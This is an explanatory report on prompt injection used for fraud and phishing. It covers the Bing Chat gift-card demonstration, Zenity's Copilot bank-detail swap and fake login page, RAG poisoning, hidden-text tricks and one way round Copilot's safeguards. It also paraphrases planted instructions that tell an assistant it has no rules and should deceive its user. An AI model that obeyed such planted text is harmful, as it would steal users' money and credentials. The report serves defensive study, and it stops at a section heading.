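# Prompt Injection Used for Fraud and Phishing: Demonstrations Against Applications Built on Language Models

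## How planted text can turn an application against its user

Prompt injection is an attack on a language-model application, which is a product that passes a user's request and other material to a language model, then shows or acts on what the model returns. Examples include search chatbots, email assistants and programs that shop for their users. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow instructions that neither the user nor the operator, who sets up and runs the product, gave or authorised. Attackers can use prompt injection for fraud when the application handles mail, passwords or money. They can also use it for phishing, which means deceiving a person or a program into handing over login details or other secrets, often through a fake page.

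The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how developers build these products. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content (anything an outsider could have written), then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

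### What the model reads

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from all the tokens so far, so everything it takes into account has to reach it as one stream of text. The application assembles that stream. It usually starts with the operator's instructions, which set out the assistant's purpose and rules, and adds the user's request. It may also search for stored or online text relevant to the request and add what it finds. The model can also call tools, which are functions that act outside the conversation, such as sending an email or making a payment. The application adds whatever a tool returns to the stream as well.

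An agent is an application that chooses and carries out several steps with tools, so the context its model reads grows as it works. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents, describes the context at any step as the user's task plus all the actions and observations so far, where an observation is what a tool returned. The model chooses its next action based on that context, the software runs it, and the new observation is added to the context. If an attacker wrote part of an observation, that text becomes part of the context the model uses to choose its next action, even though the model and its rules haven't changed.

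Developers label the pieces of text that a model receives. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives every message one of five roles in the format for its gpt-oss models: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the policy for such labels, a "chain of command" in which each instruction has an authority level. A web page fetched by an agent arrives under the tool label, and the model should use it as information without obeying any instructions in it.

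But the labels only guide the model and can't force it to comply. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent that attack by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the user's input as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent, because underneath "there is only ever 'next token'". David C thinks a complete fix may never come.

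In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used controlled experiments on four models to measure how weak the role labels are. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model attributes to a piece of text. They trained them on identical text wrapped in different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the labels had determined which role the model attributed to the text, the probes would have registered tool output. Instead, they put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88% and never put "tool" above 20%.

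In a second experiment, the researchers hid the same command, to send away a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and changed only the text around it. Some versions stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time where the command scored lowest on the probes' measure of user text, and 70% where it scored highest.

In another of the paper's agent tests, most models resisted ordinary planted commands, which succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance more to memorized attack patterns than to an ability to identify where text came from, which would explain why unfamiliar wording still works. Their probes covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work.

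### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows in a staged demonstration how this can defraud the operator. Tenable, a security company, used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without writing code, to make a travel-booking agent that could create, look up and edit reservations. The customer records and card numbers were fake. Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions, and it declined to list its tools when a tester first asked, but it gave the full list when the tester slightly reworded the request. The tester then asked for several reservations by number and received other customers' card details.

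The $0 booking was even simpler. The agent needed permission to edit reservations so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests, and that permission also covered the price field. In response to a typed request, the agent cut the price from $1,000 to $0. The model's compliance was only part of the fault. The permission was also too broad, since an ordinary booking form would not let customers edit the price. In a real business, the operator would have lost revenue, and its other customers would have had their card details leaked.

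In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an application later reads for someone else, so the attacker never has to use the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when prompt injection mostly meant people attacking their own sessions. In one of their first demonstrations, Microsoft's Bing Chat offered its user a fake gift card. The planted text can be on a web page that a search retrieves or in an email. Users can also copy a passage containing it from the attacker's site and paste it into a chatbot.

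The person harmed is then usually the user, who made an innocent request and whose permissions the attacker uses. One exception is David C's example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's screening system approves it, which harms the employer running the system. Definitions of prompt injection also vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as the work of a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which would exclude the Tenable test. Indirect injection suits fraud against users because the attacker has to get text into someone else's session.

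### What an attack needs

An indirect attack needs a way to reach the model, an instruction the model follows, and a way to have an effect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses older security terms for the first and last of these. A "source" is a route through which the attacker can influence the system, and a "sink" is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The instruction needs separate attention because models refuse many planted instructions.

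In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a small firm uses an assistant that reads the inbox and can forward mail. A criminal emails the firm an invoice for a modest sum. Below the total, the criminal hides an instruction, worded as a routine accounting step, to forward the month's supplier correspondence to an outside address. The next morning, the bookkeeper asks the assistant for a summary of new invoices.

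An attacker can reach the assistant through the user's inbox because anyone can send email to it. When the assistant fetches the message to summarize it, the hidden lines enter the model's context along with the visible ones. Whether the model follows the hidden lines depends on the model and the wording. According to OpenAI, blunt commands often worked on early systems, while the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. One example from 2025, which outside researchers reported to the company, was written as a friendly office email about restructuring. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request.

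The forwarding tool sends the criminal real supplier names, amounts and due dates. These details are useful for invoice fraud, in which a criminal sends an organisation a false bill or changed bank details to get it to pay them. The bookkeeper may meanwhile get an accurate summary.

This particular theft fails if any of the three is missing. An assistant with no forwarding tool or other way to send data out, for example, cannot leak the correspondence. But removing tools has limits, because planted text can either add an action or change one that the task requires, a distinction drawn by He and colleagues. Forwarding was an extra action that a summary never required, so a check on which tools the task needs could catch it. If the bookkeeper had instead asked the assistant to forward the invoice to the firm's accountant, the task would need the forwarding tool, and the planted text would only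 have to change the address.

An attacker does not need injection if the bookkeeper tells the assistant to pay invoices as written. False bank details in plain view are enough, as in ordinary invoice fraud, except that software makes the payment instead of a clerk. The AttriGuard paper excludes such cases from its scope because the user has let the document determine what the assistant does.

### Three roles in a fraud

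Planted text can harm a user even if the application never uses a tool. It can make the application show a false answer that leads the user to follow a link or make a payment. Greshake and colleagues warned early that people might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a controlled experiment to test how far an assistant could sway its user when a seller controlled only the text attached to its own product. That text told a personal assistant to favour the product, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The seller never saw the user's private information. The share of trials in which users chose the product rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three test environments. The users were language models, so the figures do not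 carry over to people. The product facts stayed true, so this was steering rather than fraud, but a swindler would have no reason to keep them true.

In other cases the application itself is deceived. A browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms for its user, may mistake a counterfeit shop for a real one and enter the user's card number. A convincing appearance can be enough to cause this, and the attack is then phishing that deceives a program instead of a person. It counts as prompt injection only if the page also contains instructions for the agent.

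The application can also carry out the harmful act itself, as when the bookkeeper's assistant forwards the mail. Security engineers have long known about the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A user who reads a lie can still hesitate before paying, but if the agent makes the payment, the user has no such chance unless the software asks for confirmation first.

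### Hidden text

Hidden text is text a model can read but a person cannot see. It is possible because people see the finished page, while software often extracts the underlying text, which can differ. In a March 2026 report, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the methods of hiding text it had found on live websites. One page, a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, contained 24 injection attempts aimed at automated advertisement checkers. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working checker.

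Attackers often hide planted text with ordinary page styling. They set it to zero size, make it transparent, colour it white on white, place it far off the edge of the screen or tell the browser not to display it. They can also put instructions in parts of the page's code that browsers do not show, such as an element's attributes. A script can assemble the text after the page has loaded, so a scanner that checks the original source will not find it.

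Some invisible characters, placed between the letters of a word, defeat filters that search for particular phrases. Others can encode an entire message. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a false invoice, seen in October 2026, that hid an instruction by writing it in invisible Unicode "tag" characters and placing it inside a white element with one-pixel type.

Documents have the same gap between what a reader sees and what software extracts. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the assistants Claude and Codex a PDF of an algebra quiz with five numbered questions on the page and a sixth only in the file's text layer. Asked for a complete answer sheet, both solved the sixth and noted that it was not part of the visible quiz. They ignored stranger hidden requests, including one to identify themselves. Howard ran each condition once per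 assistant, so the test can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But it shows that a model can ignore suspicious instructions in a document and still let harmless-looking hidden text change its work. In an invoice, that text could be a changed account number.

Planted instructions do not have to be hidden, because someone who asks for a summary has often not read the original. Unit 42 also found instructions in plain view.

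### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal was reached. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the goal was defined. In the bookkeeper's case, a tester could count success when the assistant drafts the forwarded message, when the message is sent, or when the firm pays a false bill, and the same attack would have a different rate under each definition. Wang and colleagues counted a success only when the simulated user explicitly chose the product, not when the assistant merely recommended it.

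The number of tries matters just as much. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that published success rates generally count goals achieved rather than attempts that worked, and that each goal may have taken hundreds of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99^392). Their examples are jailbreaks, in which users talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, but the same arithmetic applies to a criminal who can send the same email to thousands of inboxes.

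A person or program, often another language model, also has to judge each trial. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is right on 80% of each system's outputs can still report failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, if it overcounts failures for the first and undercounts them for the second. Tests of agents can partly avoid this problem by checking whether the harmful tool call took place.

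Finally, an attack's success rate depends on what the attacker knew about the defence. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned with that knowledge, can get past defences that do well against fixed attacks. In tests by He and colleagues, their own defence let through no fixed attacks, but 6.6% of adaptive ones when the model was Gemini 2.5. Rival defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of adaptive ones.

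## Bing Chat and the fake gift card, 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions by searching the web and summarising what it found, with links to its sources. *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, came out the same month. The researchers had no access to Bing Chat when they wrote it, but gained access soon afterwards. Their May revision, renamed *Not what you've signed up for*, contains the gift-card fraud. The fraud is a staged demonstration in which the researchers wrote the planted text and played the user.

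### Mock applications and a live chatbot

The researchers first built mock chat assistants with tools to search the web, read the page the user had open, fetch a web address, handle email and contacts, and store notes between conversations. The tools returned material prepared in advance instead of reaching the outside world, so a search for Albert Einstein produced a doctored copy of his Wikipedia article. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next token every time. This makes a result easier to reproduce, but a success with one exact wording doesn't show how often the attack would work if the user asked something slightly different.

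The February version used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the attacks often worked poorly. The model tended to lose track of planted instructions, and when the researchers tried to make it coax out a user's real name, it often never asked. The May revision added GPT-4, which followed planted instructions much more readily, even though the researchers had included a warning to avoid prompt injections in its operating instructions.

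The GPT-4 mock-up passed tool results to the model under the "system" label, so a planted email arrived with the same label as the operator's own rules. This may have helped the attacks.

The live tests used Edge, Microsoft's browser, which let people talk to Bing Chat in a sidebar next to the page they were viewing. With the user's permission, Bing Chat could read that page. Kai Greshake explained in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* that Bing inserted some of the current tab's content when a sidebar conversation began. Bing Chat therefore received that content even if the user didn't ask about the page. The researchers used test pages stored on their own computers because text planted on a public site could have affected other people.

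### The gift card

The page in the fraud demonstration contained text written to look like a system notice. According to this notice, the usual assistant had gone offline and been replaced by one with no rules. The replacement's secret aim was to convince the user that they had won a $200 Amazon gift card and had to follow a link and log in with their Amazon details to receive it. It had to keep calling itself Bing Chat and never reveal its instructions. The planted text ended with a line in the assistant's own voice accepting the task, so that the model appeared to have already agreed.

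Bing Chat then told its user about the prize and asked them to verify their account. The attacker had supplied the prize and the link and instructed Bing Chat to persuade the user quickly without raising suspicion. Bing Chat wrote the sales pitch itself, adding a smiling emoji and its own urgency. As instructed, it also hid the link behind wording that suited the message.

These friendly labels mattered because the web address is often the best clue that a login page is fake. Bing Chat wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a link can show any words in place of its address. A user who saw only the words had to take an extra step to see where the link led.

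In a related test, Greshake and colleagues planted instructions for Bing Chat to include a harmful link in its answers wherever it fitted. One answer ended with links to two genuine search results, followed by the attacker's link. They classed this as a way to spread malware, but it would work equally well for phishing. It may also be harder to spot than the gift card, since it offers no surprise prize that might make the user suspicious.

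Links could also send information to an attacker, who needed some way to collect what Bing Chat learned because it had no email or payment tool. In one demonstration, the planted text instructed it to find out the user's real name, add the name to the end of a web address, and present the link as further reading. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker's site. In another demonstration, which Vice describes, the chatbot claimed to be placing an order for the user and asked for their credit card details.

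The researchers expected people to trust such messages more than a phishing email because the situation was new. Email users had been warned about phishing for years, but almost nobody had encountered a search assistant working for a criminal. The gift-card offer also appeared under Bing's name, in a conversation the user had started. The researchers thought people would be less likely to check answers from a chatbot connected to a search engine than from one without web access.

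This was a reasonable prediction, but the paper offered little direct evidence for it. One study it cites found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people who knew it came from a chatbot, but that is very different from persuading them to give up a password. The paper also acknowledges that the models sometimes pushed malicious links too blatantly to be believable.

### Why the attack took little skill

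The planted text only had to state a goal, and the model supplied the method. This helps a fraudster, who doesn't know what a visitor will want to talk about and would otherwise need a script for each subject. Greshake and colleagues report that their instructions often worked on the first attempt. They left spelling and grammar mistakes in the instructions to show how little care the attacks required.

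Bing Chat also kept to the injected aim as the conversation went on. Greshake told Vice that an injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. The researchers suggest in a footnote that this may have happened because replies shaped by the attacker stayed in the model's context and influenced later ones, but they did not test this separately.

Sometimes the chatbot looked for evidence to support the attacker's aim. In one test, the planted text instructed it to persuade users that the New York Times was untrustworthy. The chatbot ran searches and cited an article about the newspaper losing its "verified" badge on Twitter as proof that the paper had lost credibility. The article was real but did not support the claim. A scam with similar citations could look well researched to anyone who didn't open them.

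Requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them could get through when they came from a web page. The researchers inferred that Microsoft was filtering what users typed and what the chatbot answered, but not the outside material it read. Checking that material for suspicious phrases would not have been enough. When the researchers encoded the harmful-link instructions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, Bing Chat decoded and followed them.

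The planted text could also be very short. In the February mock search application, the researchers hid 34 tokens in the middle of a Wikipedia article, 1.8% of the text the model was reading. These tokens made the model search for a particular keyword, and the search result contained the main instructions. Those instructions only made the assistant talk like a pirate, but the test suggests that an attacker who can slip one line into a popular page could keep the rest of the attack elsewhere. The researchers didn't try this on Bing Chat because Bing would have had to index a public page containing the injection.

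### The email that forwarded itself

The mock email assistant showed what an injection could do in an application with more powerful tools. When the user asked it to check for new mail, it fetched a message written to the assistant itself. The message contained a false claim that the user had set the assistant up to obey this sender, and an instruction to send the same instructions to every contact. The assistant looked up the address book, emailed all three people in it, and only then told the user what it had done.

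The email's visible text was a party invitation. A criminal could replace it with a false invoice, which recipients would get from someone they knew. If their assistants also obeyed the instructions, the message would keep spreading without anyone choosing to forward it. Greshake and colleagues compare this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. However, they tested only the first step. They supplied the email and the contact list, and no second assistant received the copies.

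### From a chatbot's message to a stolen password

Greshake and colleagues published selected examples but no attack success rates. They left that measurement to others, explaining that a proper one would have to vary the users' questions, the topics and the planted wording, repeat each test, and check whether the deception held up over several turns. Outsiders would also have had trouble repeating the Bing Chat tests exactly, because they had no control over the model's settings.

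The demonstration had no real victims. The researchers showed that a web page could make a widely available chatbot deliver a phishing message in the chatbot's own words. They did not run a user study, so it remained unknown whether people would have followed the link and entered their passwords, as the fraud required.

Because the sidebar tests used local pages, they also could not establish whether Bing's search would find a planted page and pass its text to the model. They apply to someone who already has the attacker's text open in the browser and has allowed Bing Chat to read it. Greshake pointed out to Vice that the attacker would not necessarily have to own the site, because a comment on someone else's page could contain the injection.

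Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, provided some evidence from public pages. In MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), he described adding a message in white text to an online biography and using it to inject Bing. This was a single informal test and did not involve fraud, but it reduces the likelihood that the attack worked only because the researchers' pages were local.

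### Microsoft's response and the later product

The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft and OpenAI. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, linked to their first public Bing Chat demonstration on 1 March. A day later, Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action to protect customers and that the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge". This limited the number of people at risk, but Microsoft gave no details of a fix. The May paper includes a conversation from 4 April in which planted instructions still disrupted Bing Chat's searches.

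Microsoft did fix a related flaw that spring. *Bing Chat*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how a comment or advertisement on a page could make the chatbot display an image from an attacker's server. The planted text contained instructions to add private information from the page to the image's address, so the browser sent that information to the attacker when it loaded the image. The user did not have to click anything. The blogger reported the problem on 8 April and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. As far as the blogger could tell from outside, part of the fix was to allow images only from a few trusted sites. That blocks one route for stolen data, whether or not the model still follows planted instructions. It would not have stopped the gift-card message, which relied on the user choosing to click an ordinary link.

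Microsoft (2023) renamed Bing Chat to Microsoft Copilot on 15 November, two weeks before Greshake and colleagues published their paper, which used the chatbot as its title example, at a security workshop in Copenhagen. Microsoft (2025) treats indirect injection as a continuing risk and lists several layers of defence, including ways to separate untrusted content from instructions.

Microsoft began merging its consumer and business Copilot apps in August 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*). The sidebar assistant was still part of Edge that autumn, although Windows Central's *Microsoft's Copilot migration can leave Edge Sidebar users without the AI assistant* found that the move to the new version had temporarily left some people without access.

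Microsoft says users can connect the merged app to their email, calendar and cloud storage. In 2023, an attacker had to plant text on a page the user would open. If the user's inbox is connected, an attacker can send the text by email instead. Researchers later tested whether assistants would pass on phishing messages when summarising emails.

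## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the swapped bank details, 2024

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for businesses that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can read its user's work email and files, so an attacker can reach it by sending a message. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat demonstrated this on 8 August 2024 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Both worked for Zenity, which sells security products for AI applications. Bargury had co-founded the company and was previously a security architect at Microsoft. In their main fraud demonstration, an employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gave the attacker's account number with a reference to a genuine company file beside it.

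*Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) described the demonstrations as proofs of concept, not as evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot this way.

### How an unopened email gets into an answer

Copilot finds company information through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot’s RAG System* describes how Copilot searches an index of the user's material for items close in meaning to the question and adds their text to the model's input. That text can come from emails, Teams chats, calendar entries or files in the company's online storage.

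Sharbat worked out the format by getting Copilot to print parts of its own input. This took dozens of attempts because Copilot often produced nonsense. Each file reached the model with its title, type and date, followed by a label and the contents. Each email had a similar layout that also included the sender's name and address and the time it was received, according to Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages*.

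The model could therefore see who had sent an email, but it would not necessarily treat a stranger's message with more suspicion. According to the slides for the Black Hat talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot did not distinguish outsiders' Teams messages from colleagues'. The slides illustrate this with a real and a fake "Kris Smith".

Copilot searches the mailbox itself, so the employee doesn't have to open the attacker's email, but the email has to match a question the employee later asks. In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Bargury argues that matching a question is easy, since the attacker needs only its gist and Microsoft suggests ready-made ones, such as a request to summarise recent email. A question about one supplier's bank details is harder to predict. The attacker has to know or guess that the company pays that supplier, and somebody has to ask Copilot instead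 of checking the accounts.

### A false document with no instructions

Five days before the talk, Sharbat published a simpler test in Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning*. RAG poisoning means planting false material where an application's search will find it. In the test, an employee, Jane, wanted to mislead her colleague Kris about who would be Microsoft's next chief executive.

Jane's Word document began with the question, which made it a very close match for Kris's search. Jane had a chatbot write the rest by asking it for a passage that would lead another model to the chosen answer. She then shared the file. Kris didn't open or accept it, but when he asked Copilot the question, Copilot named Tamir Sharbat as the next chief executive.

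The document contained a false statement rather than instructions to Copilot, so the test was not prompt injection in the strict sense, although it exploited the same retrieval step. The attack was easy because Jane worked at the same company as Kris and the test included no genuine company record with a different answer. Copilot also showed the source of its answer, and a careful reader could have noticed that Jane was the file's author.

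*ConfusedPilot* (2024), a research paper on Copilot, examined this danger within a company. It found that shared documents could change Copilot's answers and keep legitimate documents out of them.

### The bank-details demonstration

Sharbat's first attempt failed because a company usually has its suppliers' real bank details on file. Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a file planted to change Copilot's answer to a question about the bank details of an invented firm, Gamma Inc. As a trial run, the file instructed Copilot to print emojis instead of answering. Copilot ignored the instruction and gave the correct details from an Excel file.

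Sharbat then addressed the planted instructions to Copilot by name. This worked, but Microsoft's safeguards sometimes blocked the response. He got around the block by using the name of Copilot's internal search function instead. Sharbat reports that the final version worked consistently, even with other files in the results, but doesn't say how many times he tried it.

The Black Hat demonstration used the same approach in an email about an invented supplier called TechCorp Solutions. The email contained the question that an employee was likely to ask, a false answer with the attacker's account number, and instructions for the model. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) describes Bargury showing a reporter how to hide such text from the recipient in the email's underlying code.

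The employee, who had not opened the email, asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details. Copilot's search returned the email along with the company's own material. The planted instructions told the model to treat the false details as its only source, disregard the other results, and attach a particular reference. Copilot answered with the attacker's account number. The reference beside it still led to a genuine file, which Bargury said the victim had created (Schwartz, 2024, *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*).

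Some press accounts left out the instructions. Lazzaro, for example, describes an email that presents the attacker's bank details as the supplier's, and Copilot then finds and repeats those details. That would be a simpler attack, closer to Jane's document. The version on the slides needed the instructions to suppress the correct answer and control the reference.

In 2025 the demonstration became a case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* summarises the case as ending with the victim sending money to the attacker. This payment is what would happen if the employee believed the answer, not a recorded loss. As Torkura (2025) explains in *AI Red Teaming Case Study*, the case was a red-team exercise, in which researchers attack a system to test it.

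### What a reference proves

Copilot shows references so that users can see where an answer came from. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains how they work. To cite a source, the model writes a numbered marker. The number refers to an entry in the list of sources that Copilot retrieved for that question, and the application turns the marker into a link.

The model decides where each citation marker goes, so anyone who can steer the model can also move the markers. Sharbat and a colleague, Gal Malka, made Copilot cite sources that it would otherwise have left out. They could not invent a source, because each marker had to point to something Copilot had already retrieved. This limit did little to hinder the bank fraud, because a question about a supplier's account will normally retrieve the company's real file on that supplier, and the attacker can make Copilot cite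 that file so that the false details look credible.

An employee who opened that file would probably have found the right account number and noticed the mismatch. Kris would only have found the same false claim in Jane's document, which Copilot had correctly cited as the source of its answer. A correct citation shows where a statement came from, but the source's author may be lying. Before paying, the company needs a check that doesn't depend on its inbox, such as calling the supplier on a number it already has.

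### The fake login page

In the phishing demonstration, the employee asked Copilot how to reach the administration page for Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for building business applications. The attacker had again sent an email in advance. It contained a plausible description of that page, which helped Copilot's search find the email. It also contained instructions to look up the attacker's site on the web and reply only with a short phrase offering access to the administration page, with a reference attached. The reference linked to a fake Microsoft login page that would collect the employee's password.

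According to the Black Hat slides, one of Microsoft's safeguards kept web addresses and images out of Copilot's answers. But Copilot did show links to its web search results. A second post, Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, explains that planted text could make Copilot fetch a site the attacker chose and show the user the link.

This attack had two requirements that the bank-details attack didn't. The fake page had to appear in Bing's results, and the user's Copilot had to have web search switched on, which Sharbat says was not the default at the time. The employee also had to click the link and type in a password, much as in the Bing Chat gift-card demonstration. But the request was more believable, because an employee who has just asked how to reach an administration page expects to log in.

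### Attacks that began with a stolen account

For both frauds, the attacker only had to get an email to the victim. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) lists three other demonstrations separately as "post-compromise", meaning the attacker had already taken over someone's account.

In one of them, a tool called LOLCopilot found the people the victim worked with most and looked up the latest exchange with each. It then had Copilot write each person a phishing message in the victim's style. Bargury told TechTarget that the team had made the tool very slow so that criminals would struggle to use it at scale.

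The label "automated phishing machine" fits best here. Colleagues would have little reason to doubt a message that came from a real account and mentioned a real conversation. But the attacker was logged in as the victim and could type requests straight into Copilot, without planting any text for it to retrieve. The demonstration therefore shows how quickly an attacker could exploit a stolen account, but not how easily an outsider could get in.

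Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a staged payment fraud with the same starting point, a compromised mailbox, in this case a chief executive's. Copilot found a $247,500 wire transfer awaiting final approval. The attackers then used Copilot to draft an urgent email in the executive's style, asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank account. As in the TechCorp case, the aim was to redirect a payment the company already expected to make, but here the attackers first needed control of the chief executive's account.

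### Why a false fact is harder to filter than a command

Microsoft's main filter for these attacks, Prompt Shields, scans text before the model acts on it. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said in May 2024 that it looked for signs of instructions embedded in the text, Schwartz reports. Planted commands often have such signs, for example addressing the assistant, mentioning its functions or telling it to ignore other sources.

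A sentence giving a supplier's account number has none of these signs. Honest suppliers send the same kind of sentence, including when they change banks, so a filter that blocked it would also block ordinary business messages. To catch a false account number, the filter would need information about which account belongs to the supplier, which the wording doesn't provide.

A false fact without commands isn't always the better attack. If the company has the correct details on file, Copilot may use those instead, or show both. Its reference may also point to the attacker's email. Zenity's email included commands to deal with these problems, but a filter could look for those commands. Sharbat's published tests don't show how often Copilot would choose a false account number over a genuine one when the email contains no commands, because none of them tested that case.

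The attack would be more likely to work with a new supplier, because there might be no genuine record to contradict the false details. An email announcing a change of bank could also work, since it would explain why the details differ from those in the older file. Criminals already send companies such announcements, and Copilot would repeat one to an employee who might never see the original email.

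Microsoft's description of the problem has widened somewhat. In July 2025, Microsoft defined indirect prompt injection as text that a model misinterprets as instructions. A false account number falls outside that definition because the model correctly treats it as information. In a 2026 post on assistants' long-term memory, Microsoft warned about "spurious facts" as well as instructions. A false fact that an attacker plants in that memory can affect later conversations. Some newer designs track where each piece of data came from, so they can restrict the use of bank details supplied by a stranger, however harmless the wording is.

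### Microsoft's response

Zenity reported its findings to Microsoft. Lazzaro reports that Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response told Wired the company appreciated the work and was cooperating with Bargury to fix the problems.

Bargury praised Microsoft's efforts but did not think they were enough. He counted ten separate safeguards in Copilot, including checks on inputs and outputs, and wrote that the attack still got past all of them as of 11 August 2024. He expected that if Microsoft blocked his wording, finding a replacement would take minutes on average and a few hours at most. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when customers believe Microsoft's safeguards are not enough. It published no success rates that outsiders could check.

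In its July 2025 account, Microsoft separates defences that lower the odds of an attack from those that can guarantee a particular attack will fail. Prompt Shields and Spotlighting belong to the first group. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example by putting a special character between all the words, to help the model tell it apart from instructions. The second group includes limits on which files Copilot can read and blocks on known ways of sending data out, such as images and certain untrusted links. Microsoft also requires the user's approval for some actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

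These guarantees protect better against data theft than against a false account number. In the TechCorp demonstration, Copilot only answered a question. No company data left through a link or an image, and Copilot took no action that needed approval. The employee would have made the payment in another system, where any approval step would have relied on someone who already believed the number was right. Restrictions on untrusted links could help against the fake login page, because that attack depended on Copilot showing such a link.

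Microsoft says an injection counts as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft or unintended actions. A wrong answer that leads a person to pay a criminal doesn't clearly fit either category, although it could cause a much larger loss than many data leaks.

### Later tests, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. Zenity Labs pointed out that EchoLeak used the same way in as its own attack almost a year earlier. An ordinary-looking email sat in the mailbox until the user asked about earnings reports, and Copilot retrieved it along with real company data. The email then made Copilot leak that data through an image's address, as in the 2023 Bing Chat flaw.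 The fix addressed this particular attack, but Copilot still had to read incoming email to be useful.

Zenity returned to Black Hat in August 2025 with a new talk, *Pwn the Enterprise*. In its summary of the talk, Zenity states that the previous year's attacks on Copilot "still work today". In the Copilot demonstration it lists, a user who asked for a summary of their emails is shown a phishing link.

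The same swap of payment details also worked against Google's Gemini assistant. A user asked Gemini for a supplier's routing details, which identify the bank that should receive a transfer, and got the attacker's instead. The attacker only had to send an email or a calendar invitation. This suggests that the weakness comes from how such assistants mix outsiders' messages with company records, rather than from a fault specific to Copilot. Zenity described the problem behind its ChatGPT attack as fixed, but listed its Gemini report only as closed after more than 90 days.

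By 2026 Copilot had become better at spotting crude attacks. In a test by the security company Permiso, it refused to summarise an email containing an obvious planted command, but it sometimes failed to catch commands in longer, more natural emails.

At Black Hat in August 2026, researchers from Rubrik Zero Labs, a data security company's research team, used a single poisoned document to take over a Microsoft 365 Copilot session. Callahan (2026), in *Remote Prompt Execution Is a New Vulnerability Class*, explains that the attacker could then keep sending instructions and receiving replies, with the user's own access to data and cloud systems. The 2024 attackers had far less control, since they had to write all their instructions in advance and wait for a user to ask the right question.

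## Summaries that carry phishing messages: Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, 2025–2026

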